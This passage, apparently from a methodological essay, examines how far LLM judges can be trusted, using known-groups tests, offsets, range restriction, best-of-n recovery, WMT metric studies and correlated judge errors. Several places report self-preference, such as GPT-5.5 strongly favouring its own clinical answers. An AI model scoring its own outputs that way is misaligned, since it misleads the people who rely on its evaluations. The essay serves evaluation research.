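An AUC of 0.92 therefore depends on both the judge's precision and the distance between the groups. A judge twenty times as precise would get the same AUC from groups a tenth of a point apart, so the AUC alone can't show which judge is more precise.

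### Averaging over many prompts

Benchmarks average each model's scores over many prompts, so the error is smaller than for a single pair of summaries. With 1,000 prompts, the difference between two models' average scores has an error SD of √2/√1,000, or about 0.045. A gap of 0.1 is more than twice that, so the judge ranks the models correctly about 99% of the time.

This is probably the best argument for trusting a judge that has only passed a known-groups test. It depends on the errors being independent, so that the error on one prompt is unrelated to the error on the next. An offset breaks this assumption, because the judge over- or under-scores the same producer on every prompt. Suppose each system has its own offset, drawn from a bell curve with an SD of 0.3. Then

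chance of the correct order = Φ(gap / √(2 × offset SD² + 2 × error SD² / number of prompts))

With 1,000 prompts, the expression under the root is 0.18 + 0.002, where the 0.18 comes from the offsets. For a gap of 0.1, the chance of the correct order falls from 99% to about 59%. A million prompts would still give about 59%, because more prompts shrink only the 0.002. For a gap of 2, however, the judge gets the order wrong about once in 700,000 tests.

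The table repeats the calculation for other offsets, always with 1,000 prompts and an error SD of 1.

| Offset SD | Correct order, gap of 2 | Correct order, gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 0.3 | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 56% |
| 1 | 92% | 53% |

A judge with no offsets and one with an offset SD of 0.5 would both almost certainly pass the known-groups test, but the first is reliable for comparing close competitors and the second is nearly useless for it.

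If the experts really are better than the older model, a pass shows that any offset against them, relative to that model, was smaller than the true gap in quality. An offset in the experts' favour could have been any size, because it would only have made the test easier to pass. A pass also doesn't show how the judge would treat a third system, which would have its own offset.

The 0.3 is invented, but offsets as large as the gaps between competitors do occur. The self-preference that Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as large as the difference in quality between the two models. In the table, an offset SD equal to the gap cuts the chance of the correct order to 75%.

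Close competitors often resemble each other, which can make them easier to rank correctly. Two versions of one model may share most of their offset, and the shared part cancels out when their scores are compared. If the two offsets correlate at 0.9, the chance of the correct order rises from 59% to 76%. A developer comparing two versions of a model therefore has more reason to trust the judge's ranking than someone comparing models from different companies.

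But even similar systems can differ in a way that affects the scorer. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that use re-ranking, which means producing several translations and keeping the one that does best on an automatic measure. Two otherwise identical systems could therefore have quite different offsets if only one used re-ranking.

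### Range restriction

Correlations and reliability coefficients also depend on how far apart the texts are in quality. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the texts, so pooling the experts' summaries with the older model's raised the invented judge's reliability from 0.5 to 0.75 without making the judge any better. Reliability falls when the texts are close in quality, an effect measurement specialists call range restriction. With the same noise variance of 0.5, a set of texts whose true quality has an SD of only 0.1 would give a reliability of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.5), or about 0.02.

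*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrated it with a real judge and a simulation. Zhu created 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts, so that the correct verdict on every item was known in advance. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, returned usable verdicts for 180 of the answers. It was wrong on 4.72% of the items, and its total scores correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals.

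Zhu then calculated KR-20, a common reliability coefficient that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. The judge's verdicts gave 0.52, which many researchers would consider poor. The correct verdicts also gave 0.52, so even a perfect scorer would have had a mediocre coefficient on this set of answers. The close match was partly luck, because the judge's mistakes tended to fall in the same answers, which raised the coefficient. The same number of mistakes scattered at random would have given about 0.47.

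In the simulation, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied how much the answers differed in quality. Every answer in the narrowest set had a 50% chance of containing each fact, while in the widest set the chance ranged from 10% to 90% across answers. Average KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.10, 0.32, 0.52 and 0.68 as the sets widened. A judge that was wrong 20% of the time on the widest set had a KR-20 of 0.457, almost the same as the 0.451 for a judge that was wrong 10% of the time on the next widest.

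The simulated judge made errors in both directions, but the real one almost always erred by giving credit for a missing fact. Correcting for this barely changed the range, which became 0.01 to 0.67. Zhu tested only one real judge, but the argument is mathematical and would apply to any other.

Range restriction can also make a judge look worse than it is. Zhu criticises Choi and colleagues for concluding that a model is unfit to judge if its reliability falls under 0.7, since reliability depends partly on how varied the texts are. When a team moves from distant groups to close competitors, the coefficient drops because the same amount of error is now large compared with the differences the team wants to detect, not because the judge has become less accurate.

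### Choosing among responses to one prompt

Choosing the best of several drafts from one model is different from ranking models. The drafts share the model's offset, so it cancels out. But each draft usually gets only one score, so there is nothing to average, and the chance of choosing correctly can be close to the 53% in the example.

Landesberg's experiment used responses that were close in this sense. There were four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Two came from the same Llama model with the same instructions, the third from that model with different instructions, and the fourth from a larger Llama model. The judge, GPT-5, had a respectable overall correlation of 0.47 but achieved only 21.0% of the possible improvement.

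Landesberg calls the share of the possible improvement "recovery":

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best response − quality of a random choice)

Suppose the four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages 0.74 and a perfect one gets 0.90. If the judge recovers 21% of the gap between them, its choices would average about 0.78. In the experiment, GPT-5 picked the best of four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

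The overall correlation looked respectable because the judge's scores reflected differences between prompts, which don't matter when choosing among responses to the same prompt. Some prompts got good responses from every model and others got poor ones. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. Among responses to the same prompt, where quality varied much less, the correlation was 0.27.

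The dataset also contained a deliberately bad response to each prompt, which makes it possible to compare a wide gap with a narrow one using the same judge, prompts and labels.

| Responses included | Overall correlation | Untied pairs in the correct order | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar responses | 0.47 | 67.6% | 21.0% |
| The same four and the bad one | 0.82 | 88.2% | 67.2% |

The judge got 98.2% of untied pairs right when one response in the pair was the bad one, which is in effect a known-groups test. Among the similar responses, it ordered only 55.2% of pairs correctly, counting ties as half right.

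Ties were a large part of the problem, because the judge used only about 20 different scores. Landesberg therefore had GPT-5 directly compare the responses in 7,000 pairs. The share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery in this easier, best-of-two task rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The judge could evidently detect many differences that its scores did not show. But the 500 pairs that included a bad response raised both recovery figures.

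Direct comparison still worked much better for wide gaps. Landesberg looked at pairs that had tied scores but different reference labels. The judge got 78.5% of these pairs right overall, with 66.3% right when the labels were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

Pairwise comparison also did not help in every setting. In a stricter test, judges compared every pair among four responses and chose the overall winner. Recovery fell from 26.2% with single scores to 12.3% with comparisons for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. These tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, respectively, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. GPT-5's 79.8% is far above its 21.0% in the main experiment, so recovery figures from different set-ups should not be compared.

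Rescaling a judge's scores can raise their correlation with reference labels without improving the judge's choices, so reporting only the correlation can be misleading. Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores to match the labels more closely without changing the order of the scores. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed (−0.3 percentage points), because a choice depends on which score is highest.

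The five judges, which Landesberg compared on about 500 shared prompts, varied greatly.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The correlation was lower within prompts for every judge, but GPT-5.2's choices were still good, and newer judges may do better. Landesberg took the reference labels unchanged from an earlier project, and they are only a proxy for quality. But recovery was also low, at about 30%, in a separate test on maths problems, where answers are either right or wrong.

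Some evaluations now control for differences between prompts. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) describes a competition for automatic evaluators in which the organisers calculate agreement with human ratings separately for each question and then average the results. An evaluator therefore can't raise its score by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, but it can still do so by detecting obviously bad answers, so the score also depends on how close the competing answers are in quality.

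### Easy and hard pairs in benchmarks

RewardBench (2024) included pairs of graded difficulty, built from MT-Bench answers that already had ratings out of 10. Easy pairs combined an answer rated 10 with one rated 1, medium pairs a 9 with something between 2 and 5, and hard pairs a 7 or 8 with a 5 or 6. The easy pairs are close to a known-groups test with the widest possible gap. Reward models of that period generally did much better on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs than on its hard ones.

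That drop may reflect more than the smaller gap in quality. Many of the hard pairs came from another benchmark, where some wrong answers were written to look attractive, so a misleading surface cue could cause a model to fail even when the difference in quality was large. The hard comparisons in RM-Bench have the same problem.

RewardBench 2 is meant to be harder than its predecessor, and most of its prompts ask a judge to find one good answer among four. But the gaps in quality between its answers may still be wider than those judges face in practice. Landesberg measured 86.7% recovery on 300 of its prompts, compared with 31.8% on 512 maths prompts that also had four responses each. The two sets differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, a high score on RewardBench 2 would be a poor predictor of how well a judge chooses among four similar drafts.

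### Two bad translation systems

Machine translation researchers have studied this problem longer than anyone working on language model judges. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares automatic metrics with human ratings every year. For a long time, the usual test was whether a metric's average scores for a set of translation systems correlated with human scores for the same systems.

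Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the 2019 results. Of the 22 systems translating from English into German, two were much worse than the rest. The table gives each metric's correlation with the human scores, with and without those two systems.

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two worst |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 |
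| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

BLEU and chrF count the sequences of words or characters that a translation shares with a human one. ESIM and YiSi-1 use neural networks to compare the two texts, while YiSi-2 compares the translation with the original text.

With all 22 systems included, the five metrics looked almost equally good. Removing two systems showed that YiSi-2 could not rank the other 20 at all, although it had correctly identified the worst system as bad. ESIM and YiSi-1 still ranked the 20 well. A metric that can detect a wide gap in quality may therefore fail to rank close competitors, and the correlation across all 22 systems was little help in predicting which metrics would fail.

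Outliers do not always inflate a metric's correlation. YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a poor English–Russian system, and its correlation rose from −0.77 to 0.13 when Mathur and colleagues removed that system. For Gujarati–English, removing the outlier raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. For Lithuanian–English, most metrics correlated equally well with or without the outlier.

They also warned against reading too much into failures among close competitors. WMT's organisers had noticed that, for some languages, correlations fell to zero or below when they kept only the four best systems. But with so few systems, replacing just one can change the correlation greatly. For German–English, BLEU agreed perfectly with human judgments on the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 on those ranked first to fourth. If the true differences are tiny, even the human ranking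 may be largely chance, and a metric that disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong.

Researchers mostly use metrics to compare two systems, so Mathur and colleagues also looked at individual pairs of systems. Papers typically reported improvements of 1 or 2 points on BLEU's 100-point scale, but differences of that size matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time. Even with differences of 3 to 5 points, people found the two systems similar in quality about a quarter of the time.

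WMT has since changed how it tests metrics. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) recounts that in 2021 researchers introduced pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as people do. A single outlier has limited influence on this measure because, among 20 systems, it appears in only 19 of the 190 pairs. A metric that ranked the outlier correctly and ordered the rest at random would score about 55%, although its correlation with human ratings could be very high. The current measure, soft pairwise accuracy, also accounts for how certain the differences between systems are, so a metric scores higher if its differences are uncertain where those in the human ratings are.

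These tests now include language model judges. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 12 of them alongside older metrics, using output from about 20 translation systems for each language pair. GPT-4.1 had the highest score for ranking systems, at 0.849, just ahead of a metric based on OpenAI's o3 model.

GPT-4.1 did much worse on individual passages, where the task was to rank different translations of the same text. It scored 0.489, below the 0.554 of chrF, a 2015 formula that only matches characters. Lavie and colleagues included a control metric that was given each translation but not the original, so it could not check whether the meaning was right. The control scored 0.494, about the same as GPT-4.1. On whole systems, the control scored only 0.572.

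This fits the calculation for the invented judge, in which averaging nearly random verdicts over many texts produced a good one. The organisers were surprised by how well the older metrics did and could not fully explain it, so the result for passages may be partly due to that year's long and difficult texts.

GPT-4.1's 0.849 is an average over all pairs of systems, and the organisers deliberately included translations of widely varying quality, so its score for the closest systems alone would probably be lower. There was also some evidence of offsets. Lavie and colleagues repeated the analysis on a selection of systems to deal with those that optimise for automatic metrics. The score of COMET-22, a metric trained on human ratings, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely moved. This would be expected if COMET-22 had been overrating particular systems, an error that averaging over more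 passages would not have removed.

### The sickest and the healthiest

Medical researchers face the same choice when they evaluate a diagnostic test. They can compare people known to be ill with a separate group of healthy people, which is a known-groups test. Or they can test patients who come to a clinic with suspicious symptoms, which is closer to how doctors will use the test.

*Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) examined 184 studies covering 218 evaluations of tests. It measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. Studies with separate groups of ill and healthy people reported odds ratios three times as high, on average, as studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

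A threefold difference in odds would still leave the invented judge useful for telling good summaries from bad ones. A cut-off of 6.5 on its scale puts 84% of each group on the right side, an odds ratio of about 28. Dividing that by three gives about 9, which corresponds to 75% of each group on the right side. But medical tests only have to separate ill patients from those who are not ill, and the two groups may still differ a great deal in a clinic. Ranking two systems a tenth of a point apart is much harder, so the loss of accuracy could be far greater.

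Doctors call the problem spectrum bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that studies tend to recruit the sickest patients and the healthiest controls, so a test misses few cases and raises few false alarms. The paper notes that this may inflate the measured accuracy of AI systems that read medical images, because these studies leave out people with other conditions that resemble the disease.

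Some experiments have varied the gap directly. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* reviews a laboratory study in which police examiners tried to identify people who had taken drugs. For every drug given at more than one dose, the examiners were less accurate at the lower dose. The study's highlighted accuracy figures came from doses three and six times the usual prescription level.

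This effect does not always occur. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled several studies, then repeated the analysis without the four whose controls were not suspected of having the disease. The estimated accuracy hardly changed, although only five studies remained and the estimate of how often the test detects the disease was quite uncertain. This may be because the tests look for DNA from the tuberculosis bacterium, which is absent both in healthy people and in people whose back pain has another cause. Similarly, a judge that checked every claim in a summary against the original paper might distinguish well between close competitors.

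## When judges disagree about the same systems

Suppose two judges both score the experts' summaries well above the older model's, but one ranks new model A above new model B and the other ranks B above A. If either model is better, one of the judges has the order wrong. Both judges passed the known-groups test, so passing is not enough to show that a judge ranks A and B correctly.

*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example. It compared systems that propose research ideas, ran each system with several language models, and had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score the ideas. The table gives average soundness scores, out of 5, for an existing system called ResearchAgent and for the paper's own multi-agent system.

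| System and the model it used | Score from GPT-6 Astra | Score from Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchAgent with GPT-6 Astra | 4.01 | 3.48 |
| Multi-agent system with GPT-6 Astra | 3.93 | 3.65 |
| ResearchAgent with Qwen3.8-27B | 2.54 | 2.92 |
| Multi-agent system with Qwen3.8-27B | 2.74 | 2.80 |

Both judges scored the ideas from GPT-6 Astra well above those from Qwen3.8-27B, a weaker model, which amounts to passing a known-groups test. But the judges disagreed about which system was better when both systems used GPT-6 Astra. They disagreed again when both systems used Qwen3.8-27B, and each judge now preferred the system it had rated lower before.

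Some disagreements are harmless because the systems may be equally good, or chance may have produced the difference in scores, which is quite possible with gaps this small. The judges may also be measuring different things. Liu and colleagues found that the multi-agent system's average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 when they expanded the same ideas into fuller write-ups, so one judge may have given more weight to detail and the other to logic. Both could then be accurate, but a researcher who wanted to assess logic could rely on only the second.

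### What the size of a split implies

The share of judges on each side limits how accurate they can be on average. If 6 out of 10 judges prefer system A to system B, their average accuracy on that pair is 60% if A is better and 40% if B is better. If they split evenly, their average accuracy is 50% whichever system is better, the same as expected from random guessing.

A similar limit applies to two judges over many pairs of systems. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, provided there are no ties. If they disagree on a share d of the pairs, then

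d/2 ≤ average accuracy ≤ 1 − d/2

Disagreement between judges can prove that they make mistakes, even when nobody knows the right answers. If two judges disagree on 30% of pairs, their average accuracy is at most 85% and could be as low as 15%. If they never disagree, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

### Answers to doctors' questions

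In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. The answers came from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Then 149 practising physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialties, rating accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The three general-purpose models judged the same pairs.

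In the main analysis, the specialists put OpenEvidence first and GPT-5.5 last on all five qualities. The judges mostly agreed with them about the best system but not about the rest. Feng and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four systems make six pairs, or 30 across the five qualities, so the average correlations can be converted into counts of pairs if there were no ties.

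| Judge | Average correlation with specialists | Pairs in the specialists' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 14 |

A judge that put OpenEvidence first on every quality would rank at least 15 pairs in the same order as the specialists. GPT-5.5 did so for only 12, so it must have put another system first on at least one quality. It probably chose itself, since it showed strong self-preference on accuracy and clinical utility.

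Correlations based on four systems are very imprecise. A random ranking has a tau of zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. Averaging over five qualities reduces the standard deviation, though probably not by much, because the specialists' rankings were similar from one quality to the next. Gemini's lead over Claude is a difference of three pairs, which is weak evidence that Gemini is the better judge.

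Parts of the specialists' ranking were also uncertain. On accuracy, they preferred Gemini to Claude in 28.5% of comparisons and Claude to Gemini in 26.4%, and rated the two about equal in the rest. A judge that ranked either one higher would not clearly be wrong. GPT-5.5's low rank was much clearer, since its answers beat OpenEvidence's on accuracy in 14.7% of comparisons and lost in 45.0%.

Length may have influenced the specialists too. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. On accuracy, its loss rate exceeded its win rate by 23 percentage points when its answer was shorter, but the two rates were about equal when its answer was longer. Longer answers may have been more accurate, but the specialists could also have mistaken thoroughness for accuracy.

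OpenEvidence collected the ratings and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers worked for the company and the statistician did not know which system was which. The judges used one prompt and minimal reasoning, so they might have matched the specialists better with a more careful setup.

### Judges that change places between benchmarks

How a judge compares with other judges can depend on the benchmark. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks: MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, with labels for which answer is correct. The table shows how often five of the judges agreed with the labels, excluding pairs labeled as ties.

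| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 89.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 88.3% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 92.0% | 86.8% |

These judges score within about two points of each other on MT-Bench, but the best and worst are 30 points apart on JudgeBench. Scores on RewardBench, part of which resembles a known-groups test, gave little indication of this gap. Llama 3.3 70B judged 89.2% of RewardBench pairs correctly, but its JudgeBench score was closer to chance than to Claude Opus 4.6's score.

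According to the paper's abstract, judges moved by up to 14 places between benchmarks, but in the paper's table of ranks Llama 3.3 70B falls 15 places, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. These ranks exaggerate the instability, because all 21 judges scored so close together on MT-Bench that neighbours were typically less than one point apart, and 5th place there meant very little. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on every benchmark.

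Norman and colleagues also corrected the judges' agreement for chance, using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than its percent agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 84.9% agreement but a kappa of 0.511. Chance seems to explain less than a quarter of that drop, because with three possible verdicts and chance agreement of about one third, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest probably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out and kappa appears to include.

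Kappa can also make the judges look worse than they are, because people often disagree about MT-Bench too. In Zheng and colleagues' original study, two human graders agreed on 63% of comparisons when ties were included, a kappa of about 0.44. The 21 judges had kappas from 0.376 to 0.511, so they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

Repeating the same judgments would not have exposed the weakest judges. Qwen 3 8B had the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench, but it was almost perfectly consistent when it judged the same MT-Bench pairs again (reliability 0.992). Yet it favoured one position so strongly that answers in that position won about 69% of the time, even though every answer appeared in both positions. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited most of the newer models' reasoning, so those models might do better in normal use.

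### Data reports and physics essays

On DSArena, a website for comparing AI data analysts, users submit their own data and choose between two unlabelled reports. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, had three judges decide 500 of these comparisons. GPT-5.6 Luna, MiMo V2.6 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each agreed with the users on 66% to 67% of them. The researchers also ranked the 12 models by the users' votes and by each judge's votes. Luna's ranking correlated with the users' at 0.455, MiMo's at 0.538 and Sonnet's at 0.643, so judges that agree with users about equally often on individual comparisons can still rank the models differently.

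With only 12 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 to differ significantly from zero, and only Claude Sonnet 5.5's did. The users' ranking was also imprecise, because each model appeared in an average of only about 83 of the 500 comparisons.

It is also unclear whether the users or the judges were right. When the two reports had different numbers of figures, users chose the one with more figures 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the judges. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 41% of these, while the judges did so in 68% to 78%. This doesn't show that the judges were right, because they had decided which report was more correct. Users probably chose the report most useful to them, which isn't necessarily the one with the soundest statistics.

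Agreement can vary just as much between tasks within one subject. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared human marks with those from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. It also averaged the models' marks to form a committee. Two of the models could not read images, so only three marked the plots.

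| Task | Rank correlation with human marks, single models | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| University exam questions | 0.606 to 0.690 | 0.696 |
| School and textbook questions | 0.724 to 0.845 | 0.849 |
| The same questions, with a model solution | 0.817 to 0.885 | 0.885 |
| Scientific plots | 0.838 to 0.909 | – |
| Short essays | −0.013 to 0.154 | 0.088 |

The high correlations for school and textbook questions partly reflect how easy it was to tell the answers apart. GPT-3.5 wrote all the answers, and human markers gave 57% of them full marks. Since the average mark was 62%, the rest must have averaged about 12%. The models therefore mostly had to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is much easier than ranking several decent answers.

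For the essays, Yeadon and colleagues also showed the models a marking guide and examples with their marks. The committee's average error fell from 13.4 marks out of 100 to 3.2, less than the average difference of 6.8 between two human markers. But its rank correlation with the human marks was still only 0.034. The models now gave roughly the marks that essays usually get, with little relation to which essays were better. A team that looked only at the average error would have concluded that the models marked better than people.

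### When experts disagree with each other

The human markers did not agree on the essays either, with an average rank correlation of only 0.054 between two markers' scores. The essay result therefore does not quite show that the models cannot mark essays.

Low agreement between experts limits how well any judge can appear to do. Suppose each expert's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and two experts' scores correlate at r. A perfect judge would then correlate with one expert at √r, and with the average of k experts at

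√(k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

With five markers and an r of 0.054, a perfect judge of the essays would correlate with the average mark at only about 0.47. The models probably did worse, since the 95% confidence interval for the committee without examples ran from −0.17 to 0.34. But the study could not have distinguished a fairly good marker from a useless one.

The most favourable recent results come from tasks on which experts agreed with each other somewhat more. Liu and colleagues had three experts score 72 research ideas on six qualities. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. Weaker judges had lower correlations, down to 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B.

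By the same reasoning, a perfect judge would correlate with a single expert at √0.57, or about 0.75. If 0.59 is GPT-6 Astra's average correlation with individual experts, its correlation with the quality they were all trying to score would be 0.59/0.75, or about 0.78, which is about as good as one expert. If Liu and colleagues instead compared the judge with the average of the three experts, its correlation with that quality would be only about 0.66.

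This is evidence for using GPT-6 Astra to score ideas of this kind, but it does not settle which system was sounder. Soundness was the only quality on which the judge agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other, and the comparison did not include Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra also wrote all 72 ideas, so the result cannot show whether it would score another model's ideas fairly.

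In *The Alien Space of Science*, the judge of research reports agreed with experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. Five people with graduate degrees evaluated each of the ten pairs of reports, and the judge agreed with the majority on eight pairs. One might conclude that the judge was more accurate than a typical expert.

That conclusion depends on the experts usually being right. If each expert independently picks the better report 70% of the time, two experts will agree 58% of the time, as they did in the study. A judge that agrees with them 68% of the time would then be right about 95% of the time. But two experts will also agree 58% of the time if each is right only 30% of the time, perhaps because polished writing misleads them. The same judge would then be wrong about 95% of the time. The first case is much more plausible, but the agreement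 figures fit both equally well. The figures are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 80% for the judge's agreement with experts.

### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

A team without expert labels might use several judges and trust the verdicts they share. This works well if the judges make independent mistakes, because many judges are then unlikely to make the same one. Researchers can check this by measuring how strongly judges' errors correlate on items with known labels, then estimating how many independent judges the panel is worth:

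effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of those labels may be faulty, since a wrong label makes every correct judge look mistaken. But about half of the shared errors followed one pattern, in which the judges reported a contradiction but the item was not labeled as one.

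*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the effective number above 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. If each judged 100 pairs, a researcher who treated the 1,000 verdicts as independent would calculate much too narrow a margin of error. By the formula, it should be about 1.7 times as wide.

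Yeadon and colleagues found that on 13 of the school and textbook questions, all five models gave full marks to an answer that the human markers gave zero. These answers looked right and had sensible units, but the number was wrong. One gave the force on the bottom of a swimming pool but left out the pressure of the air above it. When given the correct solution, all five models wrongly gave full marks on only two questions. But the number of questions on which all five gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks rose from 9 to 12, partly because they rejected correct answers written in a different form from the solution.

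A bad reference can cause shared errors too. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the models a deliberately wrong reference solution, all five models gave a score of zero to each of five answers that human markers had given full marks. Another judge given the same solution might well have scored them zero too.

### What a panel of judges can fix

Averaging several judges reduces random errors and dilutes biases that only one of them has, such as a preference for its own writing. In *SynthAVE*, the panel did better than any of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

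Mixing judges from different model families does not always help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that on one dataset, errors were clearly more similar within families than across them, but the ten judges were still equivalent to only about 3.4 independent ones.

Using several judges may help only a little when the models being compared are close competitors. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of ranking two new models correctly. A majority of nine independent judges would be right 73% of the time. If the nine are worth only about two independent judges, the majority would probably be right between 60% and 65% of the time, which are the rates for one and three independent judges. In the physics study, the committee was at best slightly better than the best single model. A committee is still useful because a team often does not know in advance which model is best.

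A panel can also do worse than some of its members. In the clinical study, the three judges combined ordered 14 of the 30 pairs as the specialists did, fewer than Gemini or Claude alone. Feng and colleagues found that the judges tended to report more extreme preferences than the specialists did, so GPT-5.5's strong preference for its own answers may have outweighed the other two judges' preferences.

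Averaging judges' scores does not remove a bias that every judge shares. All five models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment preferred products described by GPT-4, while people did not. A panel of those five models would have been unanimous, so a team that relied on unanimity would have been especially confident in the result.

Some teams may prefer to use a panel's disagreements to decide which cases to send to people. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested whether the same cases are hard for people and models. They compared human ratings of 1,600 news summaries with ratings from 17 fairly small models. For each summary and criterion, they measured how far the ratings were from those expected given the summary's overall quality and each rater's severity, and treated large deviations as a sign of a hard case.

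When the researchers kept only the expert raters and the larger models, the two groups' estimates of the summaries' quality had a rank correlation of 0.69, but their estimates of which cases were hard had a rank correlation of only 0.09. With all the raters included, consistency with the source article was hard to judge for the models in 75% of cases and for people in 51%, while the models had fewer hard cases than people for coherence. Having people review the cases where the model judges disagree could therefore work well, because many of those cases will be easier for people. But it would miss the cases where every model judge makes the same mistake.

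## Outputs optimised against the judge

Selecting outputs by a judge's scores, or training a model on those scores, makes the texts that the judge overrates more common. An error too rare to appear in a validation set can then have a large effect.

### The best of 16 drafts

Suppose a model writes several drafts of the same summary, and a judge's score for each draft is its quality plus an independent error. Both follow bell curves centred on zero, and quality has a standard deviation (SD) of 1. If scores correlate with quality at 0.5, then

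0.5 = 1 / √(1 + error variance)

so the error variance is 3, and the scores have an SD of √(1 + 3) = 2.

This judge could easily pass a known-groups test. If experts' summaries were on average 4 units better than an older model's, with the same spread, d would be 4/2 = 2 and the AUC would be 0.92, as in the earlier invented example.

Now let the judge pick the best of 16 drafts. The highest of 16 draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.77, so the winning draft has an expected score of 2 × 1.77, or about 3.5. Its expected quality is

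score × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance) = 3.5 × 1/4 ≈ 0.9

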